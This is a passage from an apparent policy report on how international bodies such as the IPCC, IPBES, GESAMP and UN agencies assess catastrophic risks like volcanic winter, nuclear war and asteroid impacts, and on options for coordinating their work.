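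Benjamin Preston, a RAND researcher who was a coordinating lead author of two IPCC assessments, wrote in Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* that the IPCC does not define catastrophic or existential risk. He said its authors use the terms sparingly in the more than 10,000 pages of the sixth assessment. One possible reason is that calling an outcome catastrophic is partly a value judgement. Preston also suspected that authors were deliberately softening their wording, since thousands of published studies use such language.

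Kemp and colleagues proposed a special report on catastrophic climate change. They also wanted "integrated catastrophe assessments", in which researchers would study climate change together with other dangers, such as new weapons and large eruptions. The researchers would run standard disaster scenarios through models of food supply or finance, much as regulators stress-test banks, to see where shortages or export bans might follow.

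The IPCC's seventh assessment covers abrupt changes, high-impact events and tipping points in a chapter instead of a special report. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The chapter, Chapter 8 of the physical science volume, is the first the IPCC has devoted to these topics. Its draft title in the IPCC's *AR7 Chapter Outline* (2025) was "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system". The agreed version uses the phrase "low-likelihood high impact events" and includes tipping points only as an example of "critical thresholds".

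In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, held a workshop in Paris. Participants objected to the term "low-likelihood" because it suggests that the IPCC has assessed an event's likelihood and found it low, when the likelihood is often unknown. WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) records that they proposed "high impact potential" instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* reports that the IPCC plenary had earlier put off a decision on an expert meeting about the same subject. Co-sponsored workshops do not need the plenary's approval, so scientists could meet before governments had decided.

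Chapter 8 will cover thresholds, early warning signs, whether changes are reversible, and how their climatic effects could cascade. It belongs to the working group on physical science, so it will not cover everything that Kemp and colleagues asked for, and its outline has no heading on famine, mass death or the collapse of states. The Paris workshop gave an example of the difficulty, in which simultaneous droughts in several major farming regions lead to a global food shortage. One working group would assess the droughts and another the shortage, so somebody would have to connect their findings even though both groups belong to the same assessment body.

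Researchers disagree about whether the worst cases are neglected. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) agrees that researchers should study them, but argues that the IPCC and public debate already overemphasise them, citing the heavy use of RCP8.5, the highest of the IPCC's emissions pathways. *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replies that the risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Climate scientists also disagree about tipping points. Hegerl's slides for the WCRP's assessment, *Assessment paper on high impact climate events*, describe researchers as split on both the evidence and how worried to be.

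Both sides may be partly right about the IPCC. Thousands of studies can use RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway, without any of them examining how a food crisis might turn into a war. More use of RCP8.5 would not fill that gap. Researchers could assess such risks without that pathway, because Kemp's group thinks that even modest warming could contribute to a catastrophe.

Other hazards have a similar problem. The treaty on biological weapons covers small attacks as well as ones that could kill a tenth of humanity. Sundaram and Mani chose biological threats and nuclear war as examples of relatively advanced governance, but even in these areas they could not tell whether anyone had planned for the most extreme scenarios.

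### From a darkened sky to a food crisis

A nuclear war, a very large eruption and a major asteroid impact could all block out sunlight and cause a famine. Existing bodies cover only some of the steps between these events and a famine.

1. **Particles rise high into the atmosphere.** Burning cities send up soot, eruptions send up gases that form reflective droplets, and an asteroid impact throws up dust. The asteroid network would give warning of an impact, and the UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war can assess what a war would do. Large eruptions have no equivalent body.
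2. **The surface cools.** Stauffer and colleagues expect an eruption of magnitude 7 or more to reduce rainfall as well as temperature, with effects that could last a decade or longer. The IPCC assesses natural influences on the climate, which include eruptions, but the outline of its next physical science volume has no heading on nuclear winter or giant eruptions.
3. **The ozone layer thins.** A small nuclear war between India and Pakistan could damage it as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia, according to a modelling study described by Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*. More ultraviolet radiation would then reach people and crops all over the world. The ozone panels have the right experts to assess this step.
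4. **Crops fail.** Stauffer and colleagues cite estimates that a large eruption could cause a loss of calories for 1 billion to 2.9 billion people, and that up to 5 billion could starve to death in a nuclear winter. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that a war would be worse by a particular factor. The IPCC assesses what warming does to harvests, but sudden cooling is a separate problem.
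5. **Trade stops.** Governments that fear shortages may ban food exports, and countries that depend on imports could then go hungry even if their own weather barely changed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could send food prices soaring and bring down water and power systems. No existing assessment body covers this step.

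The early steps have more expert coverage than the later ones, where most of the deaths would occur. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which introduces a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives his rough estimates of the deaths. Nuclear explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as the fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could then kill ten times as many as the explosions. On these estimates, fallout would cause about one death for every hundred from famine and collapse, yet radiation is the one effect that a UN scientific committee has studied since 1955.

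Some of this imbalance has a good reason. Toon considers deaths from blast, burns and immediate radiation relatively easy to calculate, and deaths from environmental change difficult to predict. To estimate the size of a famine, researchers need to know which targets the attackers would choose, how much fuel would burn there, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would wash out, before they can model the climate and then the crops. If they overestimate the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, their later estimates of the damage will also be too high.

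### Why separate assessments undervalue shared protection

Sundaram and Mani summarise a classification by Avin and colleagues (2018) that sorts catastrophes by how the harm spreads and which system fails. It places an asteroid, an eruption and a nuclear war close together, so anything that protects the food system would help against all three.

Separate assessors could miss the combined risk, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an eruption, a war and an impact each have a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one eruption in a century is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the chance is the same for a war and for an impact. The chance of at least one of the three disasters in a century is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

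Suppose a food reserve would cost a fifth of the losses it would prevent in any of the disasters. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above 20%. A volcanologist who considers only eruptions puts the chance at 9.5% and advises against building it. The asteroid and nuclear experts do the same calculation for their own hazards and give the same advice. None of them has made a mistake, but the chance of needing the reserve for at least one of the disasters is 26%, so it is worth building.

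Real hazards differ widely in probability. Cassidy and Mani's estimate for large eruptions was 1 in 6 per century, while Rhodes and Kemp's figure for asteroids works out at well under 0.1% per century, so adding asteroids to eruptions barely changes the total risk. Adding nuclear war might change it a great deal, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. A reserve that could cover one failed harvest would also run out early in a decade of cold. The calculation is a reason to add up the risks before deciding on the reserve, but the total may still not justify it.

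The example also assumes that the disasters are independent. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025), whose framework Sundaram and Mani also describe, explain why they might not be. In their framework, hazards interact with vulnerabilities, which can amplify the harm. For example, an export ban after a poor harvest amplifies the harm by spreading the shortage to countries that had normal weather. The framework also includes "latent" risk, which does no harm in ordinary times but becomes active when the state of the world changes, for instance after a catastrophe.

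Climate change could create both vulnerability and latent risk. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the top four maize-producing regions, which found that the annual chance of production falling by more than 10% was 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. If a volcanic winter began after several years of such losses, much less grain would be in store. Kemp and colleagues also warn that warming could make it harder to recover from a nuclear war. An assessment of either disaster that assumed today's climate would underestimate the harm.

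Vulnerability can also make a smaller hazard matter more. Lara Mani and colleagues argued in 2021 that a moderate eruption could do global damage at a "pinch point", where volcanoes are close to busy shipping lanes, undersea cables and other critical systems. A list of hazards ranked by physical size would leave such eruptions out.

### Are the interactions worth assessing?

Possible interactions between hazards multiply much faster than experts can study them. The ten hazards on Stauffer and colleagues' list, together with climate change and AI, form 66 possible pairs and 220 groups of three. Many of these combinations are speculative, and some are probably trivial. A body with a mandate to assess interactions in general could spend years just diagramming possible links.

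Uncertainty also compounds when an estimate depends on a chain of steps. If the estimate could be too high by a factor of two at each of five steps, the final figure could be 32 times too high. Specialists may agree on the first step but have almost no data on the last, since nobody has seen modern trade respond to a decade of failed harvests. Government reviewers could fairly ask whether the result was an assessment of existing research or a hypothetical scenario with estimated figures.

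The research comes from a small community. Sundaram and Mani found only 131 documents on "global catastrophic risk" in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, although many relevant papers do not use the phrase. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 65% of recent work in the field, and authors in Africa about 1%. Rhodes, Kemp, Sundaram and Mani have all worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so their agreement that governance has large gaps is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected groups would be. An assessment body would need authors who do not already share this view, and might struggle to find enough of them.

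Specialists also know how to prevent disasters. Astronomers can find an asteroid decades ahead, and engineers may be able to deflect it, whereas a food reserve only helps after a disaster has happened. Prevention matters most for the dangers that people create. In a 2025 study that Sundaram and Mani cite, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that natural hazards such as asteroids and eruptions have little potential to cause human extinction. He was less sure about nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI, and wanted more work on preventing them. With a limited budget, hiring a few more arms control or biosecurity experts might reduce the total risk more than funding a team that studies how hazards combine.

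These objections are strong against the more elaborate interactions, such as an eruption that leads to a war that leads to a pandemic. They are weaker against the loss of sunlight, because several kinds of disaster could cause it, whether or not one disaster leads to another. Experts could estimate the resulting loss of food without first agreeing on the probability of a nuclear war. The work would need crop scientists, trade economists and climate modellers, and none of the existing bodies has a mandate to bring them together for this purpose.

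## What could a coordinating layer do?

A coordinating layer could do something as simple as arranging a meeting twice a year, or as demanding as organising an assessment of food supplies after a loss of sunlight. The table lists six possible functions, from least to most demanding, with rough estimates of the staff each would need.

| Function | Authority | Staff and money | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
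| Regular forum of chairs | An agreement to meet | One or two staff, and travel | The chairs |
| Common definitions and probability terms | None over anyone's findings | A small drafting group | Each body that adopts them |
| Aligned calendars | The right to propose dates | Part of one post | Each plenary, or the parties to each treaty |
| Assessment of assessments | A mandate to review published reports | A team of experts for about two years | The sponsor, but not the bodies under review |
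| Jointly commissioned reports | Agreed terms of reference | A secretariat, expert meetings and peer review | Every sponsor, and every plenary involved |
| Budget for topics nobody covers | The right to choose subjects | A predictable fund and a few staff | The donors |

Meetings, shared terms and aligned dates make existing assessments easier to combine but don't produce new ones. A coordinator that spends its own money on neglected topics is close to a hybrid, and becomes one if it also has a few experts of its own.

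### A forum of chairs

The closest precedent for a forum of chairs is a group that brought together the chairs of several biodiversity treaties' scientific advisory bodies. It met only five times before disbanding for lack of resources, according to *Better use of the world's expertise in navigating the polycrisis* (Bridgewater and Kim, 2025). The fifth meeting was a two-day session in Dublin in March 2012, according to CBD's *Fifth meeting of the Chairs of the Scientific Advisory Bodies*. Since the group disbanded, only the treaties' secretariats have been left to coordinate.

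It is discouraging that the group could not raise even the small amount it needed. Governments may also have lost interest because in 2012 they created IPBES, a platform that assesses biodiversity much as the IPCC assesses climate change.

Peter Bridgewater once led the secretariat of the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, and Rakhyun Kim studies environmental governance at Utrecht University. They make four proposals for environmental assessment:

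1. Add the climate and desertification treaties, WHO, UNESCO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to the group through which the biodiversity treaties' secretariats coordinate. It should meet at least every six months.
2. Revive the chairs' group and add the leaders of the IPCC, IPBES, the new panel on chemicals and UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook*. UNEP's deputy head would chair it, and it would resolve overlaps and point out what knowledge governments will soon need.
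3. Make continuous reporting the norm. The chairs' group would shape the direction of assessments, with the agreement of each body's plenary.
4. Question whether each treaty should go on publishing its own "outlook", and work towards one main source of knowledge.

Bridgewater and Kim prefer this to merging the bodies, which they think would take too long and do damage in the process. Their proposals leave out asteroids, nuclear war and AI, but a chairs' group for catastrophic risk could work the same way. It would struggle to resolve overlaps, though. The IPCC's chair cannot drop a chapter that governments have agreed on, even if other bodies cover the same subject. The chairs could identify an overlap and suggest who should deal with it, but each would then have to persuade their own members.

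The UN's Chief Executives Board, chaired by the Secretary-General, already brings together the leaders of about 30 organisations, including WHO, the World Bank and the IAEA, usually twice a year. Senior officials do much of the preparation in its High-Level Committee on Programmes, which has also set up an inter-agency group on AI. The Board's members include the parent organisations of several assessment bodies, such as WMO and UNEP, which founded the IPCC. They could ask their staff to prepare a common approach to catastrophic risk without a new treaty or plenary.

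But the Board does not control the organisations it coordinates. The book chapter *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks* explains that the specialised agencies have their own charters and governing bodies, and often their own money. Health ministries direct WHO while environment ministries direct UNEP, so the same government can give the two agencies inconsistent instructions. An agency head who makes a promise at the Board still needs the agency's governing body to fund it. The Board is also made up of agency heads rather than the chairs of expert panels, so scientists are one step removed from it. It has no seat for a voluntary network like the one that tracks asteroids.

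The Board's committees can also disappear. Its predecessor had a subcommittee on oceans and coastal areas, but by 2002 governments were discussing what should replace that subcommittee, according to a plan for marine science advice published by FAO. A coordinating layer inside the Board would be quick to set up but could be removed just as quickly in a later reorganisation.

### Shared terms and dates

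Agencies can agree on a definition when they have a reason to. In 2021 WHO, FAO, UNEP and the World Organisation for Animal Health created the One Health High-Level Expert Panel. Organisations had defined "One Health" in different ways, so the panel reviewed the existing definitions and wrote a new one as its first product. Mettenleiter, Markotter and colleagues (2023), who were members of the panel, report in *The One Health High-Level Expert Panel (OHHLEP)* that all four agencies endorsed the new definition.

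Probability terms are harder to share, because the existing scales were not designed for catastrophes. The IPCC calls an outcome "unlikely" if its probability is below 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" if it is below 1%. Cassidy and Mani's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century would count as unlikely, but the same risk in any one year, about 0.18%, would count as exceptionally unlikely. The same term would cover both Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes and a 0.9% chance of an asteroid impact, which is almost high enough for the asteroid network to issue a formal notice.

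A common scale for catastrophic risk would have to state the period it covers and distinguish between probabilities well below 1%. A few specialists could draft one in several meetings. The existing bodies could keep their own vocabularies if the coordinator published a conversion table and used it to compare their reports.

Aligning calendars requires more consent. The ozone panels report every four years, and the UN's ocean assessment most recently worked in a five-year cycle, so even these two would coincide only once in 20 years. The IPCC has no fixed interval, and governments still cannot agree on the timetable for its current reports, so they are unlikely to adjust it to suit the ozone panels. Agreeing on shared scenarios would be more realistic. For example, if the IPCC and the ozone panels studied the same amount of aerosol injection, readers could combine their results even if the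 reports came out three years apart.

Bridgewater and Kim's main example of poor timing is the desertification treaty's first *Global Land Outlook*, which they say came out at the same time as IPBES's assessment of land degradation. They call this a considerable duplication of effort. The reports were published about six months apart, in September 2017 and March 2018, but the experts were preparing them over the same period, so the criticism still applies. Bridgewater and Kim also count five biodiversity outlooks since 2001 and two wetland outlooks, and compare such publishing to "zombie activity".

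Some duplication is useful, however. Three centres calculated the orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4, and their agreement gave governments more reason to trust the result. The parties to a treaty may also pay more attention to the treaty's own outlook than to a general report. Before trying to stop one of two overlapping reports, a coordinator should therefore ask whether they serve different readers or check each other's results.

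### An assessment of assessments

An assessment of assessments can be based on published reports, so existing bodies do not have to change anything. The UN has done one for the oceans. At a summit in Johannesburg in 2002, governments called for a regular UN assessment of the marine environment, to start by 2004. In 2005 the General Assembly decided that experts should first review existing assessments. UNEP and UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) ran the project, and a steering group of governments and UN bodies oversaw it.

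IOC's *An Assessment of Assessments*, the summary for decision-makers, describes how experts divided the seas into 21 regions and used standard templates to record what each region's assessments covered. They wrote separate summaries on wider subjects such as fisheries, invasive species and pollution of the open ocean. They also considered whether each assessment process was relevant, legitimate and credible, the three criteria that Cash and Clark use.

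The experts found that assessments of fish stocks and other living resources were generally the strongest, followed by those of water quality. Coverage of habitats was weaker, and coverage of economic and social conditions was poor even in regions with plenty of environmental data. The high seas were particularly neglected. Very few assessments covered different human activities, parts of the ecosystem and social effects together. The experts attributed this largely to the narrow mandates of the institutions that had commissioned the work. Many datasets also could not be combined because the people who collected them had used different sampling methods.

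A similar review of catastrophic hazards would help governments see what existing assessments leave out. Reviewers could ask every body for the worst case it assesses, the period it considers, and its assumptions about food supply and trade, then put the answers in one table. Rhodes and Kemp have done something similar for governance, but they worked as individual researchers, so no government had to discuss their results.

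The ocean review also shows how much work this takes. Its experts spent two years from March 2007 on their report. In the United Nations' *Report on the results of the "Assessment of Assessments"* (2009), the two lead agencies say that 34 outside experts, 15 international institutions and 29 governments reviewed the experts' report and sent more than 1,200 comments. Ten countries gave money, but the steering group still noted a "shortfall in resources".

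The experts also had to recommend who should carry out the regular assessments that would follow. They recommended a new panel of about 20 experts rather than GESAMP, an existing group of marine scientists that several UN agencies sponsor jointly. They estimated that the first five-year cycle would cost 20 to 28 million dollars, or 4 to 5.6 million a year, not including extra training for countries that lacked expertise.

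Governments did set up a new group, which now has up to 25 experts from the UN's five regional groups, according to the United Nations' *Approach to the assessment*. The General Assembly received the first World Ocean Assessment in 2015, 13 years after the Johannesburg summit. More than 600 scientists contributed to the third assessment, which the UN launched in June 2026, according to IISD's *UN Assessment Presents Latest Science for Healthy Resilient Ocean*.

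Supporters of a standalone panel can fairly cite the ocean process, because a review of existing work led to a new group of experts and a new series of reports. But the process also partly resembles a hybrid, because its planners wanted the new assessments to draw on existing ones as far as possible. The experts who proposed it had spent two years finding out what was missing, and the founders of a catastrophic risk panel would benefit from doing the same.

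### Reports that already cover many hazards

The UN published its first Global Risk Report in July 2025, four years after Guterres proposed one in *Our Common Agenda*. It is based on more than 1,000 survey responses from academics and other experts, civil society groups, governments, UN bodies and companies. The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* summarises some of the results. Misinformation and disinformation ranked highest among global vulnerabilities. A new pandemic was also among the main concerns, especially for respondents in sub-Saharan Africa and in eastern and south-eastern Asia. Respondents rated the world's preparedness for a pandemic at 4.2 out of 7.

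The report also describes possible futures in which progress against one risk can help with others. Better pandemic preparedness, for instance, could lead to medical breakthroughs and encourage countries to work together on climate change, provided that people everywhere have access to the benefits. Overall, it concludes that joint action between countries offers the best way to a safer future. The Independent Panel welcomed this, but its summary naturally concentrates on pandemics.

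A survey like this is useful for showing what worries people and how their worries differ by region, but like the hazard survey by Stauffer and colleagues, it cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. A hazard that has been in the news may score higher than a large eruption, which few respondents will have thought about. The rating of 4.2 is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a world rated 7 would look like. The GPMB and the Independent Panel examined preparedness in much more detail and reached gloomier conclusions.

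Misinformation also differs from most of the other dangers in that it is better described as a vulnerability than a hazard. It would not kill a tenth of humanity by itself, but it could make a pandemic much harder to control. A government cannot tell from a single ranking that mixes vulnerabilities with hazards which combinations to prepare for. Experts could use the survey to choose subjects for assessment and then examine the evidence on each, but nobody currently has the job of examining that evidence.

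UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction*, published every two or three years since 2009, relies more on data and modelling. The 2025 edition estimated the direct cost of disasters at about $202 billion a year, and the total at over $2.3 trillion when knock-on effects and damage to ecosystems are included. UNDRR therefore already has experience tracing how harm spreads from one system to another.

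The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) focuses mainly on disasters that governments can expect to face and can reduce through planning and investment. Average yearly losses are a useful measure for floods and storms, which happen often enough to provide data. They are much less informative about a disaster that has never happened, where most of the expected loss may come from one very bad year. UNDRR could add a chapter on unprecedented disasters to its reports without creating a new institution, and it has already worked with the International Science Council on definitions and hazard lists. It would still depend on the IPCC, the ozone panels and others for much of the science, which it can't require them to supply.

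### Reports with several sponsors

The longest-running test of jointly commissioned reports is GESAMP (the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection), the group that the ocean experts decided not to use. UN agencies set it up in 1969 to advise them on marine pollution and help them avoid duplicating each other's work. It now has ten sponsors. GESAMP's *Science for a sustainable ocean* puts the number of in-depth studies it had produced at 52, or roughly one a year.

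GESAMP starts an assessment when one or more sponsors request it and agree to support it. The sponsors settle the terms of reference and the membership of a working group, which a GESAMP member chairs. The group writes a report, outside experts review it, and GESAMP as a whole approves it. The report has a summary for policymakers, but governments do not negotiate the wording, so two plenaries do not have to accept the same text. The IPCC and IPBES avoided that problem in 2021 by holding a joint workshop instead of a full assessment.

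The sponsors also divide the costs. Under IOC's *(Draft) Updated Memorandum of Understanding of the Joint Group of Experts* (2008), each agency nominates two members and pays for them to attend. These members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, provides the office, and whichever agency hosts the yearly session pays for it. Any UN organisation can join by accepting the terms, and a sponsor can leave with six months' notice.

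GESAMP had ten working groups in October 2025, according to its chair (Watson-Wright, 2025, *GESAMP and SCOR*). One studies ways of using the ocean to limit climate change, with support from WMO, UNEP and the IOC. Another, on how climate change affects contaminants in the sea, has four sponsors. A coordinating layer could use the same kind of joint sponsorship to study a loss of sunlight. FAO and WMO could request a report together and recruit crop scientists and climate modellers just for that report. Each agency could then present the results to its own governing body.

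IMO supports seven of GESAMP's ten working groups. It is the only sponsor of three, which evaluate chemicals that ships carry, systems for treating ballast water, and greenhouse gas emissions from marine fuels. IMO needs this advice for its own regulations, which gives it a strong reason to keep paying. GESAMP has lasted partly because an organisation that writes rules uses its findings, which is also why UNSCEAR has kept its influence. No agency writes rules about volcanic winter, so a catastrophic risk group would start without such a sponsor.

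Even GESAMP nearly lost its sponsors' support. In 2000 they commissioned a review that asked whether they still needed the group. The four reviewers strongly recommended keeping it but wanted major changes, according to a strategy document published by GESAMP. The review finished in 2001, but the sponsors did not formally agree to continue until September 2005. WHO is no longer a sponsor, and UNIDO, the UN Development Programme and the International Seabed Authority have joined since the review.

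GESAMP has also stayed smaller than planned. The plan that FAO published called for 25 to 30 members and a core cash budget of 600,000 dollars a year, not counting individual projects. In October 2025 the group had just over a dozen members. The agencies still maintain and use GESAMP, but they have not made it large enough to monitor the whole subject.

The One Health panel is a more recent example. France and Germany proposed it in November 2020, and more than 700 people applied to join. The four agencies selected 26 experts from 24 countries, who first met in May 2021. WHO was to host the secretariat until 2024, and the other agencies would then take turns. Rotation stops one agency from dominating the panel, but staff have to learn the work again after each move.

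In *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on, or related to, human health*, Edwards and Goh compare the One Health panel with five other panels and similar bodies. They describe its rotating secretariat as still maturing, with questions about how the four agencies will manage their overlapping responsibilities. They could not establish whether the panel has a separate source of funding. The panel sits inside the agencies' partnership, and the agencies select its members and review its areas of work. The experts can give frank scientific advice, but they would find it awkward to criticise the organisations that appointed them.

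Edwards and Goh credit the panel with a definition that is used around the world, and say its wider influence is still emerging. The panel also helped the agencies write a joint plan of action for 2022 to 2026. In September 2026, near the end of that period, it published a map of international One Health governance and recommendations on how to speed up the plan, according to WHO's *One Health High-Level Expert Panel (OHHLEP)*. Carrying out the plan has evidently taken the four agencies longer than endorsing it.

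### Money for topics that nobody covers

GESAMP looks for new problems as well as answering requests. Its members have recently examined artificial light at night, sand mining and the darkening of the upper ocean, and they bring such subjects to the sponsors' attention. GESAMP's chair can also set up a small task team after an event that needs a quick response, without waiting for an agency to ask. But a full working group needs sponsors to support it, so a subject that interests no agency may get a short paper rather than an assessment.

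A catastrophic risk coordinator would face this problem constantly, because the topics that most need attention fall outside every agency's mandate. It would need some money it could spend without finding a sponsor for each study. The FAO plan gives a rough idea of the minimum. It allotted 370,000 of its 600,000 dollars a year to running an office, 120,000 to yearly meetings, and the rest to the chair's travel and publicity. A fund for assessments would be extra, and prices have risen since the planners made their estimate about 20 years ago.

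Donors would probably want a say in which subjects are assessed, and existing bodies might object if the coordinator chose one close to their own. It might help if the coordinator first offered each topic to the body with the nearest mandate, and could commission the work itself if that body had not agreed within, say, six months. The IPCC, for example, could then take on sudden cooling if its governments wanted to, but its inaction would not block others from studying it.

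### Depending on bodies with other priorities

The chairs' group, the One Health panel and the ocean review all faced versions of the same problem, which is that a coordinator without money or authority has to ask for staff time, data and attention from organisations that have their own work to finish. When budgets are tight, an agency usually protects the tasks its governing body checks. UNSCEAR has already had to postpone evaluations in its own field, so it would have little reason to lend experts to another body's study of food supplies after a nuclear war.

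*UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks* proposes a much more radical solution, in which a reformed General Assembly could pass binding laws and raise some taxes, and could then reorganise the agencies as needed. That would require changes to the UN Charter. A coordinating layer appeals to governments largely because it can be set up without changing the Charter, but this also means its powers would be weak.

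Defenders of coordination can point to GESAMP, which has worked for more than half a century with voluntary contributions and no power over its sponsors. Its record shows that such arrangements do not always collapse. But GESAMP had advantages that the biodiversity chairs lacked, including a permanent office, a written agreement on who pays for what, and a regulator that needed its advice. The chairs stopped meeting despite having a useful purpose and willing members.

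GESAMP's survival is weaker evidence that a coordinator could cover the whole of catastrophic risk. Its working groups study what its sponsors need, which leaves gaps even in marine science, where ten agencies have an interest. Catastrophic risk includes more subjects that no agency is responsible for, and powerful governments may not want a UN agency to examine several of them, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. A coordinating layer modeled on GESAMP could probably produce a good report on food after a loss of sunlight, because FAO has an obvious interest in the answer, but it would have more trouble finding a sponsor for a study of how a war between nuclear powers might begin.

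## What has joint work by the IPCC and IPBES achieved?

The IPCC's work with the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the closest test of whether two large assessment bodies can cooperate. Both have a plenary of governments and rely on unpaid experts, and their subjects overlap. Forests, for example, store carbon and shelter wildlife. The IPCC and IPBES have much more in common than bodies that study asteroids and pandemics do, but they have never produced a full joint assessment. Their main joint product is the report of a four-day workshop.

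### The 2021 workshop report

The workshop took place online in December 2020 and was the first collaboration between the two bodies, according to IPBES (2021). They assembled a steering committee of 12 scientists, who selected 50 experts on biodiversity and climate. The experts looked for ways that protecting nature and dealing with climate change help each other or conflict. They published their findings on 10 June 2021.

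Other scientists reviewed the report, but governments did not approve it. Because co-sponsorship does not imply IPCC endorsement, the experts could publish without two plenaries agreeing on every line, but their report lacks the authority of a summary that governments have approved. IPCC and IPBES authors can cite it only as they would any other publication.

Pörtner, Scholes and colleagues (2021), in *IPBES-IPCC co-sponsored workshop report on biodiversity and climate change*, drew three conclusions that depended on both kinds of expertise:

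- **Some climate measures harm wildlife.** Energy crops can replace fossil fuels, but if farmers grow a single crop over a very large area, they destroy habitats. A climate modeller who counts only carbon would miss this loss.
- **Trees can be planted in the wrong place.** Savannas and natural grasslands have plants and animals that need open ground, and they already store carbon in their soil. Planting trees there can damage an ecosystem for a smaller climate benefit than the number of trees suggests.
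- **The conflict mostly runs in one direction.** Measures to protect or restore nature usually help the climate too, whereas measures designed only for the climate are more likely to harm nature.

The first conclusion was only partly new, since the IPCC's report on land and IPBES's global assessment had both warned about very large plantations of energy crops in 2019. The third is the best argument for joint work, because the experts had to compare a long list of measures from both fields to reach it. Either body could have recruited the specialists for this comparison, but neither had done so.

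### Did it influence anyone?

Some influence came through the people involved. Hans-Otto Pörtner, who helped lead the workshop, also co-chaired the IPCC working group on impacts, which published its main volume eight months after the workshop report. David Obura, another author of the report, now chairs IPBES. At the IPBES plenary of February 2026, IPCC Chair Jim Skea said that the two bodies share a community of scientists who work on both subjects, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026).

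It is harder to establish whether this joint work influenced the text of later reports and treaties. The workshop report gave estimates that between 30% and 50% of the world's land and ocean would need protection. The IPCC's 2022 volume on impacts used almost the same range, in a summary that governments approved line by line. In December 2022 the parties to the biodiversity treaty agreed to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030. But campaigners and several governments were calling for 30% before the workshop met, and the IPCC could have taken its range from the same underlying studies. The workshop may have made the 30% figure more respectable among climate scientists.

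The two bodies were slow to arrange further joint work. IPBES's *Matters related to UNFCCC and other international bodies* (2025) reports that three successive IPBES plenaries took up the subject, and that in 2022 and 2023 IPBES asked for suggestions of topics that would benefit from collaboration with the IPCC. IPBES members had the chance to review the suggestions, and IPBES compiled them and wrote to the IPCC's chair about the compilation, but no joint assessment followed.

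In December 2024 the IPBES plenary decided to hold a second workshop on biodiversity and climate change, if it could find the money. It invited the IPCC to suggest experts and consider co-sponsoring the workshop. When IPCC governments discussed the invitation in Lima in October 2025, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland favoured co-sponsorship, and Brazil, France, Japan and South Africa were among those that supported collaboration more generally. India and Saudi Arabia warned that the two bodies have different processes, methods and mandates, and Argentina worried about the cost, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Skea said he would take the invitation to the IPCC's bureau.

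Five months later, IPBES's *Matters related to UNFCCC and other international bodies* (2026) still described the IPCC as invited to co-sponsor the workshop. Switzerland had agreed to host it in Geneva in the second half of 2026 and to pay for the travel of eligible participants. CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre near Barcelona, called the plan a step towards institutionalised collaboration. That seems generous, because the two bodies chose the steering committee for the first workshop together, but IPBES designed the second to support its own next global assessment. The IPCC would suggest names and perhaps co-sponsor the workshop.

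### One body, five subjects

IPBES has done more work on the links between subjects on its own than with the IPCC. An IPBES plenary session that opened on 14 June 2021, four days after the workshop report came out, approved the scope of an assessment of biodiversity, water, food and health. This assessment, usually called the nexus assessment, also covers how the four interact with climate change. Governments approved its summary in Windhoek in December 2024.

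IISD's *IPBES assessments seek to inform action to combat biodiversity loss* reports the assessment's finding that a wide range of social and economic trends had worsened the direct causes of biodiversity loss, damaged water, food supply and health, and contributed to climate change. The assessment found that better outcomes in all these areas were still feasible. *Highlights from IPBES 11*, from CIEEM, a professional body for ecologists, reports that the assessment also concluded that governments already have suitable measures to choose from, but that ministries working in isolation make it harder to use them.

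Five subjects form ten pairs, so a single assessment covered what would have taken ten two-subject workshops. It also needed approval from only one plenary. In June, IPBES (2026) published a factsheet of its messages on climate change, which climate officials can use even though the IPCC took no part.

But even one plenary found the subject difficult. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that participants considered the Windhoek session more challenging than any before it, and that the negotiations on the nexus assessment were especially long. In February 2026, IPBES members again disagreed about links between subjects, this time in a summary on business and biodiversity. One dispute was over references to the connections between biodiversity loss, climate change and pollution. The members reached agreement after five days of talks that ran into several evenings.

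Governments argue about such sentences because they can affect negotiations elsewhere. If a biodiversity report states that a climate policy harms forests, a delegate may have to defend that sentence in climate talks run by another ministry. A report on catastrophic risk would cause this problem more often, because a finding about nuclear war and food would concern defence, agriculture and foreign ministries.

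The nexus assessment is nevertheless the better model for a hybrid, because its experts worked on connected subjects from the beginning instead of trying to join finished reports. But it deals mainly with long-term trends, and nobody has tried the same approach on a sudden shock such as a volcanic winter.

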